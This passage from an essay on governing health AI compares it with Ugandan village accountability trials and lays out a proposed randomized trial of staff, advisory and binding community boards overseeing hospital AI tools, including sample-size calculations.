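Patients of a health AI system depend on data even more than the Ugandan villagers did, because its failures are harder to notice. A villager can see that a clinic is unstaffed, but a patient usually can't tell that a sepsis alert failed to fire. If the alert misses many cases in one patient group, each family sees only one late diagnosis and not the pattern. A report card on general satisfaction would be nearly useless to these patients.

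Social pressure will also be weaker. A village nurse has to face her patients the next day, but a developer's engineers may work in another country and never meet a patient. Blame is easier to shift as well. Ugandan staff could blame the ministry when drugs ran out. A hospital can blame the developer's model, while the developer blames the hospital for entering data badly or ignoring alerts. The board's analyst would have to work out which is right.

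A remote company does have to fear losing sales. The most dramatic effects in the review by Atiku and colleagues come from governments that bought drugs centrally. Colombia, for example, cut the price of hepatitis C drugs by more than 90%. Officials did this without lay members, and lowering a price is simpler than correcting a model, but the result supports the case for hospitals to buy AI together.

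Some of the health gain in the village trials probably came from sick people who started going to a clinic. That has no obvious equivalent in AI, since a hospital's sepsis alert, for example, already scores the patients on its wards. But software is easier to correct than people. A nurse who starts coming to work on time may stop after a few months, whereas a new alert threshold applies to every patient until somebody changes it. Software also keeps logs, so a board can check whether the hospital carried out its decision.

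The finding most likely to carry over to health AI is that people take more care when they expect questions. Ugandan staff improved slightly even though their patients applied no extra pressure. A hospital's data team might check an alert more thoroughly before a board meeting. The benefit should be largest in hospitals that now check least, by the same logic as in the village trials.

### A trial of binding boards

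A direct test would randomly assign hospitals to different kinds of oversight. One workable design needs 81 hospitals that already use AI tools capable of causing serious harm. Every hospital would agree in advance to accept whichever arrangement the lottery gave it:

- In 27 hospitals, a staff committee would review the tools and decide.
- In 27, a community board would review them and advise, and managers would decide.
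- In 27, a community board would decide, with the power to order changes or a halt, subject to appeal.

An independent team would run the same audit in all 81 every month and send out the reports on the same day. All the community boards would have the same training, pay and patient majority. Comparing the advisory boards with the binding ones would show the effect of power alone, and comparing the staff committees with the advisory boards would show what patients' advice adds. Every purchase contract would have to allow threshold changes and a shutdown, because a developer's refusal could otherwise make all three arrangements look equally ineffective.

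The main outcome would be the share of confirmed faults that a hospital corrects within 90 days. Outside experts would confirm the faults and the corrections without knowing which kind of oversight the hospital had. Suppose hospitals with advisory boards correct 40% of faults and those with binding boards 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level, each group needs about:

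7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.2² ≈ 94 faults

A hospital that is slow with one fault will probably be slow with the next, so five faults from one hospital reveal less than five from different hospitals. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between faults in the same hospital, the requirement rises by 40%, to about 132. If the audits find five faults per hospital in two years, that means 27 hospitals per group. (The rates and the correlation are guesses, and a pilot would have to check them.)

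Deaths would be a more important outcome, but a difference in deaths is much harder to detect. Suppose binding boards reduced deaths among sepsis patients from 20% to 19%. With 750 such patients per hospital each year and a correlation of only 0.01 between patients in the same hospital, a two-year trial would need about 260 hospitals per group. The researchers should still count deaths to check that no arrangement is causing serious harm.

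The trial also has to measure the harm that boards do. It would record how long useful tools stayed off, how many halts outside experts later judged mistaken, and how long each board delayed new tools. Halted software would run in shadow mode where possible. The researchers would report missed cases and false alarms for each patient group, along with what the boards cost and how much staff time they take.

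Before each vote, the responsible manager would write down what the hospital would do without the board and seal the answer. Comparing these notes with the final decisions would show how often a board changed the decision. Some managers would fix a fault early to avoid an order, so the main outcome includes every correction, not just those a board ordered.

Hospitals that volunteer for such a trial are probably more willing than most to give patients power, so a good result might not hold where managers resist. The researchers should follow the boards for at least two years after the main result, because members may lose interest and managers may learn to evade their oversight. If an audit found an immediate danger to patients, the researchers would warn the hospital and the regulator at once, whichever group the hospital was in.
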